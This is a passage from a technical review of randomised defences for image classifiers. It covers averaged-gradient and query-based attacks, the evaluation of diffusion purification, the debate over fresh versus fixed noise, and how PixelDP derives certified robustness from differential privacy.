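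This is consistent with a wide angle between the gradient and μ, because a gradient at a wider angle is also longer, and its component along μ stays the same. In the earlier example, the random error is ten times as long as μ. A gradient from one prediction draw is then about 10.05 times as long as μ and has a cosine of about 0.0995 with it. Multiplying the two gives a component along μ of 1 times μ's length. With 100 prediction draws, the gradient is 1.41 times as long as μ and the cosine is 0.71, which gives the same component.

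The remaining effect of the noise is scatter around the averaged classifier. If the error in the example is spread evenly over 3,072 directions, its component along the attack has a standard deviation of 10/√3072, or about 0.18. The attack's effect then varies by about 18% from one single-draw prediction to the next, and by about 1.8% when the defender averages 100 draws. The lead m also varies. This scatter may correct the prediction for an image that the attack has pushed just past the decision boundary, but it may equally cause an error on an image still just inside it. The measured difference of one percentage point between 1 and 100 prediction draws is consistent with this.

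This argument does not prove that an averaged-gradient attack with many draws is the strongest one. In a deep network the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, and an attack can get stuck before it finds the worst change within the budget. But a large angle between the attack and the gradient at prediction time isn't evidence of protection either.

### Noise followed by a denoiser

Much of the recent dispute is about purification, which adds noise to an image and passes it through a denoising model before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser is meant to remove the attacker's change along with the noise. In DiffPure, the best-known version, the denoiser is a diffusion model, which works in many small steps and adds fresh noise along the way. DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% against attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

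An exact gradient must pass back through all those denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, so the developers used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned both this approximation and the reliance on AutoAttack. Others then computed exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. With this technique, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) brought DiffPure down to 55.96% and a related purifier, GDMP, from a reported 90.10% to 40.97%.

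Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also checked whether their attack had reached its limit. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure scored 45.8%. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%. Both differences are well within the spread between runs, which was a little over one point. But 20 draws are not always enough. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a different stochastic defence lost about 19 points when the attack went from 5 to 20 draws per step, at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, it lost 6.3 of those points between 10 and 20 draws.

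The number of purifications used for scoring matters too. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved the attacked images and scored them separately, using either one random purification per image or the average of 50. These are their results, in percent, for DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255.

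| Attack | Scored on 1 purification | Scored on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 45.7 | 42.8 |
| DiffAttack, an earlier attack | 55.5 | 61.6 |
| Gradient that ignores the purifier | 80.4 | 86.1 |

The first and last attacks both average 20 draws per step, but the last one treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, and it hardly works. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the same shortcut does better against blurring or JPEG compression. Those operations change an image little, while a diffusion model changes even a clean image substantially. The shortcut had most overstated the robustness of an energy-based purifier, which denoises in 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 49.8% under the approximate attack and 6.1% under the exact one.

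Averaging over more purifications makes the majority prediction more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is correct. More purifications therefore lower accuracy under a strong attack and raise it under a weak one, as Liu and colleagues had seen with Random Self-Ensemble.

*DiffAttack* (2023) originally reported an accuracy of 46.88%, far below the 61.6% in the table. Du and colleagues warn that an evaluator who counts an image as broken as soon as one run misclassifies it during the attack will overstate the attack's strength. The error may have come from one unlucky purification, and the classifier might get the same image right after another.

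Results also vary more when each image is purified only once. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images and got accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With 50, the accuracies ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. Even this narrower range understates the uncertainty, because testing only 60 images gives a standard error of about 6 points by itself. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise blame inaccurate gradients and single-purification tests for inflated claims, and they propose taking a majority vote over several purifications instead.

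Two groups argue that averaged gradients are the wrong tool even when exact. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) find that averaging over all purifications can make an attack ineffective, so they concentrate on the vulnerable ones instead. Averaging can fail because the expected loss differs from the error rate. If the gradients for different purifications point in different directions, they may largely cancel, even when a single change to the image would fool many of the purifications.

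Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe the averaged-gradient attack as a transfer attack (one computed on one model and used on another), because the attacker optimises against the average while the defender classifies with a single random purification. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 71.9% when the attack used one noise draw per step and 59.3% when it used averaged gradients. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when attacker and defender shared the same fixed noise. The averaged attack had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the best attack on a particular draw, compared with 0.08 for an attack computed on a different draw.

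Liu and Wei infer that most of the apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. Part of it surely does, since Li and colleagues reduced DiffPure to 45.8% with an averaged-gradient attack at the same budget. The remaining gap to 23.7% is harder to interpret, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance has an easier task. The low cosine is also inconclusive, because in the linear case the ideal attack on the averaged classifier can also have a low cosine with the best attack on any single draw.

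### What a credible evaluation must report

An evaluation that says only that it used expectation over transformation leaves out most of what decides the result. A reader needs to know at least the following:

- what the attacker knows about the network and the noise;
- whether the gradients are exact, and if not, what replaced them;
- how many draws the attack averages per step and how many steps it takes, with results for increasing numbers of both until accuracy stops falling;
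- which loss and optimiser the attack uses, and whether it averages before or after computing the loss;
- how many fresh draws go into each scored prediction, which should match how the defender will really use the network;
- how many images the test covers, and how much the result varies between repeated attacks and repeated scorings;
- how the same network does without the noise under an equally strong attack.

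The last item matters because noise can make a network look robust while leaving it worse off, as Popovic and colleagues found when they attacked parametric noise injection with averaged gradients. All this takes a lot of computing, and Du and colleagues say that an attack with 100 steps can take several days on the slower purifiers. But Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten seconds instead of one to find an adversarial example doesn't make a defence more robust.

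Recent papers meet some of these requirements. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised defence using projected gradient descent with five restarts and five draws per step, as well as AutoAttack with averaging, the query-only Square attack and transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy nearly levels off, falling from 79.8% with 10 attack steps to 76.5% with 50 and 76.1% with 100. The last figure would put the defence slightly above the best adversarially trained model, at 75.28%, though the two were tested with different attacks. But all these runs use five draws per step, and the defence in *DRIFT* lost about 19 points when the attacker went from 5 draws to 20.

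## Does unpredictability itself protect, and against which attackers?

Averaging a classifier's scores over noise smooths them, and drawing fresh noise for each run keeps the attacker from knowing what the next run will do. Smoothing doesn't require fresh draws, because a defender could save one set of noise patterns and reuse it for every image. How much fresh draws add to the defence depends mostly on whether the attacker has the network's weights or sees only its outputs.

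### Estimating a gradient from noisy answers

An attacker who sees only scores cannot compute a gradient but can estimate one. Let f(x) be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The attacker picks a random direction u, takes a small probing step of size μ along it and computes

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

This approximates the slope of f in that direction, and repeating it in many directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient. Search attacks such as Square use only the sign of the difference, keeping the step if the lead has shrunk and discarding it otherwise.

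Noise makes the comparison unreliable because each query gets a different draw. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps) to CIFAR-10 images and found that the lead then varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If a probing step lowers the lead by 0.002, the difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 0.04 · √2, or about 0.057, which is 28 times that change. The difference therefore has the right sign only about 51% of the time. To get the sign right 84% of the time, the attacker has to average about 800 answers at each of the two points, which takes about 1,600 queries per step.

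A white-box attacker avoids this problem because backpropagation computes the slope with the noise held fixed at a single draw. Noise far too weak to stop a white-box attack can therefore still disrupt a query-only one, provided the defender draws fresh noise for every query. If the defender reused one noise pattern, the two answers would again differ only because of the probing step.

The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. In the example, a step ten times as large would change the lead by about 0.02, and eight answers at each point would be enough. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) find in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step largely determines whether an attack succeeds. When both were 0.01, an attack called NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger steps give a coarser estimate of the slope.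 On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

### Noise on the pixels

Byun and colleagues' defence takes one extra line of code. With noise of 0.01, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Six attacks with 20,000 queries per image succeeded on 87.9% of images on average without the noise, and on 10.0% with it. Three of the six attacks used only the predicted label. Label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary, where even weak noise often changes the label. During four such attacks on CIFAR-10, the noise changed the label in about 25% of queries, compared with 2% for clean images.

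Byun and colleagues also let one label-only attack, HopSkipJump, repeat each query and take the majority answer. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 22.7% of CIFAR-10 images without repeats and 18.2% with five repeats per query, because repeating left it only a fifth as many different queries. They conclude that averaging is unattractive on a limited budget, but their results show that it helps on a larger one. The success rates with and without repeats were equal at about 50,000 queries, and at 200,000 the attack succeeded on 46.6% of images with 20 repeats and 31.0% with none.

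They also argue that averaging cannot recover the noise-free score because networks are nonlinear. Their example is the sum of the squared inputs. For an image of 150,528 values that are all zero, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the average of this sum from 0 to about 15. But the shift is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one image's score from another's. In a real network the shift varies between images, but the attacker doesn't need the noise-free score, because the defended network is the noisy one and its average score is the right target.

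Qin and colleagues tested averaging more widely. Their defender used noise of 0.02, and the attackers had 10,000 queries and a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack failed, first with single queries and then with each answer averaged over ten repeats. NES and Bandit estimate gradients, while Square and ECO are search attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, averaged | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, averaged |
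|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1 | 12.1 | 35.3 | 17.1 |
| Bandit | 69.6 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| NES | 48.4 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| ECO | 72.0 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

Averaging helped Square a great deal, but it hurt ECO, and NES on ImageNet. With ten times the query budget, the attacker could average without giving up any steps, and the failure rate of NES fell to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on ImageNet.

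Qin and colleagues support their view that averaging has a limited effect with a theorem that gives an upper bound on how far the attacker remains from a solution. This bound doesn't shrink to zero however many repeats the attacker uses. But the actual distance may be much smaller than the bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the defender any protection.

In their most demanding test, the attacker could tune both the probing step and the number of repeats. Noise of 0.02 gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network little protection: the NES attack failed on 5% of images and the Square attack on 11.6%, and the noise lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. Adversarial training alone made Square fail on 49.9% of images. Adding noise of 0.05 to the adversarially trained network raised this to 73.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. Against a well-tuned attack, pixel noise therefore seems to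 work better as a supplement to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

### Noise further in, or on the scores

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added the noise to hidden layers instead. Their analysis starts from the chance that the attacker misjudges a step. Let r be the typical effect of the noise on the difference between two answers, divided by the typical effect of the probing step. For a linear network with Gaussian noise and Gaussian steps, the chance of a misjudgement is

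(1/π) · arctan(r)

This is 25% when the two effects are equal and 47% when the noise has ten times the effect of the step. It never exceeds 50%, so beyond some point more noise reduces accuracy and hides almost nothing more.

Noise is therefore well placed where r is large but few clean images change their label. A clean image is at risk when its lead is small compared with how strongly the noise moves it. Nguyen and colleagues measured both quantities throughout several networks and found a better balance between the two in the deeper layers. They also found that r tends to grow as an attack moves the image towards a wrong label, which makes the attack harder as it proceeds.

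For a fair comparison between pixel noise and hidden noise, the noise levels were set so that both lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 96.3% to 94.9%. Square with 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 0.1% without a defence, 27.1% with pixel noise and 58.4% with hidden noise. When Square used the same 10,000 queries but averaged ten for each input it tried, accuracy fell to 3.2% with pixel noise and 23.1% with hidden noise. The advantage of hidden noise was smaller for an image transformer on ImageNet, where accuracy without averaging was 66.0% with pixel noise and 69.0% with hidden noise. Against SignFlip, a label-only attack, pixel noise did better on VGG19, with 86.0% accuracy compared with 76.5% for hidden noise.

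Nguyen and colleagues also combined hidden noise with adversarial training on a smaller network. Under the Square attack with 1,000 queries, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' findings for pixel noise.

A defender can also add noise to the class probabilities that the network outputs. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ImageNet against attacks that estimate gradients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the success rate of one attack, Bandit, from 92% to 7% and that of another from 100% to 2%. A third attack, ZOO, failed even when it averaged the network's answers. But in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the averaging attack succeeded after Park and colleagues replaced ZOO's optimiser with a slower one. They also report that a white-box attacker overcame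 the noise by averaging a small number of samples.

### Random errors or systematic ones

Noise on pixels or hidden layers sometimes changes the label of a clean image. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids this by multiplying all the network's raw scores by the same random positive number. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the reported confidence varies from query to query. Because the scaling never changes the predicted label, the method does nothing against label-only attacks.

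A defender can also mislead the attacker without randomness. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, distorts the scores by a fixed wave-shaped rule, so that over some stretches the reported lead rises when the true lead falls. In 2026 two groups described the same way around it. When no step has lowered the reported lead for a while, the attacker starts accepting steps that raise it, and later switches back. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) report in *Dashed Line Defense* that this cut the defence's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. The other group, Dashtbani and colleagues, see the result as an argument for randomness, because an attacker can learn and exploit a fixed rule.

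In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that a defender should introduce systematic errors because averaging removes random ones. Their gradient confusion defence has no noise layer. For each query, it computes how the network's scores depend on the image, then changes the reported probabilities to point an attacker away from the true gradient. It leaves the top class unchanged, limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5 and adds about 15% to computing time.

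With 1,000 queries and a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, Square succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images against an undefended network. It succeeded on 80.5% with pixel noise of 0.01, 47.3% with random scaling and 30.7% with gradient confusion. On ImageNet, against an image transformer, a version of Square that averaged ten answers succeeded on 36.2% of images with random scaling and 24.0% with gradient confusion. The direction-switching tactic raised the success rate against gradient confusion to 30.1%.

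Javeri and colleagues treat 30.1% as the worst case, but the ordinary Square attack with a maximum-norm budget had already reached 33.8% on that network. Neither averaging nor direction-switching seems to have exposed a weakness specific to gradient confusion. This is unsurprising, because averaging targets random noise and direction-switching targets the wave-shaped rule. The wave-shaped rule also looked strong until someone built an attack for it. An attacker can also ignore the scores and run a label-only attack, since gradient confusion never changes the label.

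### The case against randomness

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes an attack that works only because the noise is redrawn for each submission. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier gets the image right with probability p, the chance that it is right in all N submissions is pᴺ, which is 37% for p = 0.99 and N = 100. The attacker needs no scores, gradients or optimisation. With fixed noise, the classifier always gives the same answer, so resubmitting the image gains nothing.

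They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, the majority-vote method of Cohen and colleagues. For each test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into votes of size n, and calculated how accuracy falls as the attacker resubmits. Fresh noise did worse than fixed noise at every n they tried, including 100, the value the original method used for prediction.

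Resubmitting an image is mainly a threat when the vote is nearly tied. Suppose there are two classes and the answer is the majority of 101 draws. If a single draw is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 answers. If a single draw is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right in about 84% of answers, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 18%. An attacker who can also alter the image may be able to create a near tie. The method of Cohen and colleagues may decline to answer when a vote is close, which would prevent many of these errors. Lucas and colleagues took the class with the most votes as the answer.

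Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fresh noise helps against a white-box attacker by running projected gradient descent against two versions of randomised smoothing. One drew fresh noise for each prediction, and the other reused the same noise patterns every time. Their accuracy differed when each prediction used one or two noisy copies of the image, but from about five copies onwards the two versions were equally robust. The team concludes that the robustness comes from combining several predictions around the image and that the randomness contributes nothing.

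The result for DiffPure, the purification defence, was less clear-cut. Under a gradient attack from AutoAttack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two patterns in rotation and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns in rotation did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the denoiser, because accuracy with one fixed pattern was still about three quarters of that with fresh noise.

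That conclusion depends on the 67% figure, which later attacks on DiffPure suggest is too high. In a similar comparison by Liu and Wei, DiffPure with fixed noise scored 23.7%, two fifths of its accuracy with fresh noise. The denoiser may therefore contribute much less than Lucas and colleagues thought, and the attacker's ignorance of the noise may contribute much more.

Yet even a large gap between fixed and fresh noise doesn't prove that the noise has to be secret. Fresh noise is harder to attack because one change to the image has to work for most of the possible draws, whereas with one fixed pattern the attacker only has to fool a single known network. A defender could impose the same requirement by averaging over several fixed, public patterns, and about five were enough in the randomised smoothing experiment. The DiffPure experiment rotated its patterns instead of averaging over them,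 so it doesn't show whether public patterns would protect a purifier as well as fresh noise does.

Lucas and colleagues also object that randomness makes defences harder to test. An evaluator can check a gradient attack on a deterministic defence by brute force, trying a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions around the image. They did this for k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence with misleading gradients. Of the vulnerable images found by any of their methods, the grid search found 95%, whereas projected gradient descent from a single start found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a version with fixed noise.

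### Weighing the evidence by attacker

The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lucas and colleagues themselves accept that randomness hinders query-only attacks. Unpredictability itself does protect against an attacker with a limited number of queries, since the attack would work again if the noise stayed the same. But it only increases the number of queries the attacker needs, so its value depends on what a query costs and on whether anyone would notice thousands of nearly identical images. Fu and colleagues add that researchers have done little work on query-only attacks designed for a particular defence, so the published success rates for query-only attacks are probably too low.

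An attacker may also get search directions from the gradients of similar networks rather than from queries. Byun and colleagues tried such an attack, and pixel noise alone did not stop it. Adding adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

Fresh noise helps an attacker who can resubmit an image as often as they like and needs only one error, as someone trying to get a banned image past a filter might. Averaging more draws per answer would make the answers steadier, but Qin and colleagues note that it also gives a query-only attacker more accurate answers. In the example at the start, averaging 100 draws per answer would reduce the standard deviation of the lead from 0.04 to 0.004, and the attacker would need eight answers at each point instead of 800. A defender therefore has to choose between steady answers, which resist resubmission, and noisy ones, which hide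 the gradient. Deriving the noise from the image, so that identical submissions get identical noise, would not resolve this, because the attacker could change one pixel by one brightness step and get a new draw.

The evidence that unpredictability protects a model is weakest against an attacker who knows the model fully. Fresh noise clearly helps when each prediction uses a single draw, but in the smoothing experiment, averaging over a handful of known patterns worked just as well as fresh noise. That experiment used one attack on one dataset, and a stronger attack might exploit the known patterns better. Lucas and colleagues were surprised by the close match, because fixed patterns should in theory be easier to attack. Fixing the patterns also removes the certificate, since the proof requires noise that the attacker cannot know when choosing how to change the input.

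## How does calibrated noise turn into a guarantee?

The defences described so far took their noise level from trial and error, from training or from the hardware. PixelDP, the system of Lecuyer and colleagues, calculates it from the size of attack that the network should withstand and the most that such an attack can change the values entering the noise layer. Noise at this level limits how far any attack up to that size can move the expected scores. If the top class leads by more than that limit, the prediction has a certificate.

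### From database records to pixels

Differential privacy was originally developed for databases of people's records, such as medical records, from which a curator publishes statistics. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain why publishing only totals does not protect the people in the database. If you learn how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then learn the same total with Mr X left out, you can work out whether he carries it. The remedy is to add enough noise to the published statistics that every possible result is nearly as likely with Mr X's record as without it.

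In PixelDP the image is the database and its pixels are the records. Two databases count as neighbours if they differ in one record, and two images count as neighbours if the norm of their difference is at most L. A randomised computation A satisfies (ε, δ) differential privacy at size L if, for all such images x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε limits the factor by which a probability can change. When δ = 0, changing the image can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely if ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as likely if ε = 1. A nonzero δ allows an additional change beyond that factor. The inequality holds with x and x′ in either order, so it limits falls in probability as well as rises.

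Other researchers use differential privacy during training to hide individual training examples. Lecuyer and colleagues borrow only its mathematics for PixelDP, which gives its training data no such protection. Differential privacy ensures that small changes to the records barely affect the distribution of outputs. PixelDP treats an image's pixels as the records, so an attacker who makes small changes to them barely affects the distribution. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) point out that differential privacy and robustness coincide if one measures the distance between output distributions in the same way, for which they use a family of measures called Rényi divergences. Their definition of robustness covers the whole distribution of outputs, so a certificate for the predicted label takes further steps.

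### Sensitivity

How much noise the network needs depends on what happens to the image before the noise goes in. If the layers before the noise double every value, an attacker's change arrives twice as large. The sensitivity of g, the part of the network before the noise, is the largest such magnification:

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p

Here p is the norm that measures the attack's size, q is the norm that suits the type of noise, and the maximum is over all pairs of different images. An attack of size L can therefore shift the values at the noise layer by at most Δ·L. If the noise is added directly to the pixels and p = q, the sensitivity is 1.

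A linear layer's sensitivity can be computed from its weights. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and raising the first input by 1 changes the outputs by (0.6, 0.8), while raising the second by 1 changes them by (0, 0.5). With the 1-norm for both the attack and the outputs, the sensitivity is the largest column sum of the weight matrix, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. With the 1-norm for the attack and the 2-norm for the outputs, it is the length of the longest column, 1.0. With the 2-norm for both, it is the matrix's largest singular value, about 1.08, which is slightly more than 1.0 because the attacker gains by changing both inputs at once.

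### Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. Its standard deviation is √2 · b. PixelDP adds an independent draw to each value at the noise layer, with

b = Δ·L/ε

where Δ uses the 1-norm for the outputs. This gives differential privacy with δ = 0.

To see why, compare how likely some noisy result y is for two neighbouring images. For a single value, the ratio of the two densities is

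exp((|y − g(x′)| − |y − g(x)|)/b)

The two distances differ by at most the distance between g(x) and g(x′). With many independent values, the ratios multiply, so their exponents add up to at most ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁/b. This is at most Δ·L/b, which equals ε, so no result is more than e^ε times as likely for one image as for the other.

### Gaussian noise and the limit on ε

The argument for Laplace noise requires a bound on the 1-norm of the shift, which is a poor fit for an attacker with a 2-norm budget. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, work with a noise layer of 12,288 values. A shift with a 2-norm of 1, spread evenly over that many values, has a 1-norm of about 111, so the simple conversion would require 111 times as much noise. Gaussian noise avoids this because its effect depends only on the 2-norm of the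 shift. PixelDP sets its standard deviation to

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ·L/ε

where Δ now uses the 2-norm for the outputs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values in most of PixelDP's experiments, and Δ = 1, this comes to about 2.54·L.

Gaussian noise requires a δ above zero because the ratio between two shifted bell curves has no upper limit. The further out a result lies on one side, the more likely it is to have come from one image rather than the other. Results far out are rare, and δ allows for them. When σ = 2.54·L, the ratio exceeds e only if the noise is more than about 2.3 standard deviations out in one particular direction, which happens in about 1% of draws.

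The formula is stated for ε of at most 1. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows why it can't hold for every ε. The formula's σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, but for large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ has to be at least Δ·L/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly, so the formula eventually gives too little noise. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists many papers that used the formula for values of ε where it fails.

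Balle and Wang also derived the exact condition, which is valid for every ε. If D = Δ·L is the largest possible shift and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ) differential privacy if and only if

Φ(D/2σ − εσ/D) − e^ε · Φ(−D/2σ − εσ/D) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the older formula satisfies this condition up to an ε of about 6, so PixelDP's limit of 1 is stricter than necessary. At ε = 1 and the same δ, the exact condition requires a σ of only about 1.33·D, roughly half of what PixelDP gets from the older formula. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a newer definition, Gaussian differential privacy, which also covers defences that add noise in several steps.

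### Why the rest of the network doesn't matter

The inequality so far covers only the noisy values g(x) + Z. The rest of the network, h, which may have millions of weights, computes the scores from those values. Differential privacy carries over to anything computed from a private result, a property known as post-processing. The scores are in a set S exactly when the noisy values are in the set that h maps into S. The inequality holds for every set of noisy values, including this one, so it also holds for S.

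The guarantee therefore holds without any analysis of h. In 2018 this gave PixelDP an advantage over other certified defences, which had to track the attacker's influence through every layer and worked only on small networks. The only requirement is that all information about the image reaches h through the noise layer, so a skip connection around that layer would break the argument.

An experiment by Yan and colleagues illustrates the division of labour between the noisy front end and the classifier. They put the same front end before two ImageNet classifiers, the transformer ViT-Base and the convolutional network Inception-v3. Without noise, ViT-Base was 81.1% accurate and Inception-v3 was 77.8% accurate. Moderate noise lowered their accuracy by 4.2 and 4.1 percentage points respectively, and the highest noise level lowered it by 29.3 and 27.0. ViT-Base remained more accurate at every level.

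### From probabilities to expected scores

The averaged classifier uses expected scores, so the next step is to turn a statement about probabilities into one about averages. Let A(x) be the score of one class, a random number between 0 and 1. Its average equals the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold t from 0 to 1, the probability that the score exceeds t:

E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt

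For example, suppose a score is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. It always exceeds thresholds below 0.2, and it exceeds thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 half the time. The area is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the average score.

"The score exceeds t" is one of the events that differential privacy covers. Applying the inequality at every threshold gives

E[A(x)] ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ

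This is PixelDP's central stability bound, and it requires scores with a known range. If raw scores have no upper limit, a rare event could shift their average by any amount, so Lecuyer and colleagues require δ = 0 when a network predicts an unbounded quantity.

The certificate uses the bound twice. Let k be the top class on the clean image x, and let x′ be any image that the attacker can reach. The top class's expected score cannot fall too far:

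E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε

No other class i can rise too far:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ

The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the top class is still above the highest possible score of every other class. Multiplying through by e^ε turns this into a condition on the clean image alone:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)·δ

where the maximum runs over all classes other than k. The exponent is 2ε because the top score may shrink by a factor of e^ε while the runner-up grows by the same factor.

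This is a demanding condition. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the top expected score has to exceed 7.39 times the runner-up's plus 0.186. If there are only two classes, the top score has to be at least 0.903.

### A worked example

Suppose the exact expected scores for a photograph are 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for fox, and that the noise is Laplace, so δ = 0. The condition becomes 0.90 > 0.06 · e^(2ε), which holds when ε is below ½ ln(0.90/0.06), or about 1.35.

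To get a radius, solve the noise formula for L:

L = ε·b/Δ

If the noise stays fixed, ε is proportional to the size of the attack. Suppose we add noise with a scale of b = 0.1 directly to the pixels, which gives ε = 1 for an attack of size 0.1. The table shows the most an attacker with a 1-norm budget could do.

| Attack size (1-norm) | ε | Lowest possible cat score | Highest possible dog score |
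|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.150 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The certified radius is therefore about 0.135, although the network was calibrated for 0.1. An attacker could change one pixel value by about 34 of the 255 brightness steps, or 34 values by one step each, and the label would provably stay "cat". At 0.150 the bounds overlap and there is no certificate. The bounds are conservative, though. The worst case in the third row is impossible because the fox score could reach at most 0.155, so the three scores would add up to about 0.62 instead of 1. Tighter certificates use slack like this.

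For Laplace noise, the radius is (b/2Δ) · ln(top score/runner-up score). Because of the logarithm, the radius grows slowly with confidence. Raising the score ratio from 15 to 150 increases the radius from 0.135 to only 0.251. More noise increases b but usually brings the scores closer together, so there is a best noise level for each radius.

Lecuyer and colleagues define σ as the standard deviation and give it as √2·Δ·L/ε for Laplace noise, but their rule for the certified radius omits the √2. That rule is correct only if σ is the scale b. In this example, entering the standard deviation of 0.141 would give a radius of 0.191, about 41% too large.

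Gaussian noise on the pixels, calibrated for a 2-norm attack of size 0.1 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, has a standard deviation of 0.254. The same three scores would satisfy the condition up to ε = 1.21, but the noise formula is valid only up to ε = 1, so the radius is exactly 0.1. But the same noise satisfies the inequality for many pairs of ε and δ, and the pair can be chosen to suit the image. With δ = 0.12, the radius rises to 0.117. Even expected scores of exactly 1 and 0 would give a radius of no more than about 0.145 under PixelDP's rules, so a larger radius requires a network with more noise.

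### Why δ is not a failure probability

Privacy researchers often read δ as the chance that the protection fails. A curator who published each person's full record with a probability of 5%, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, even though one person in twenty would lose all privacy. This reading might suggest that a PixelDP certificate with δ = 0.05 is also wrong one time in twenty.

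The certificate concerns an average over noise draws, so δ is not the probability that it fails. Suppose δ is 0.05 and that in 5% of draws the protection fails completely and the attacker can choose the scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these draws can lower the top class's average by at most 0.05 and raise a rival's by at most 0.05. The condition already accounts for this damage through the term (1 + e^ε)·δ. If the exact expected scores meet the condition, no attack of size L can change the label. A larger δ makes the condition harder to meet, but only sampling error can make the certificate less reliable.

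PixelDP's use of many noise draws also differs from ordinary privacy practice. Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, because the questioner can average out the noise. PixelDP runs the network hundreds of times on the same image to do exactly that. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that this does no harm, because the average of those runs only has to be close to the expected score, not private. The expected score is stable because each single run is private.

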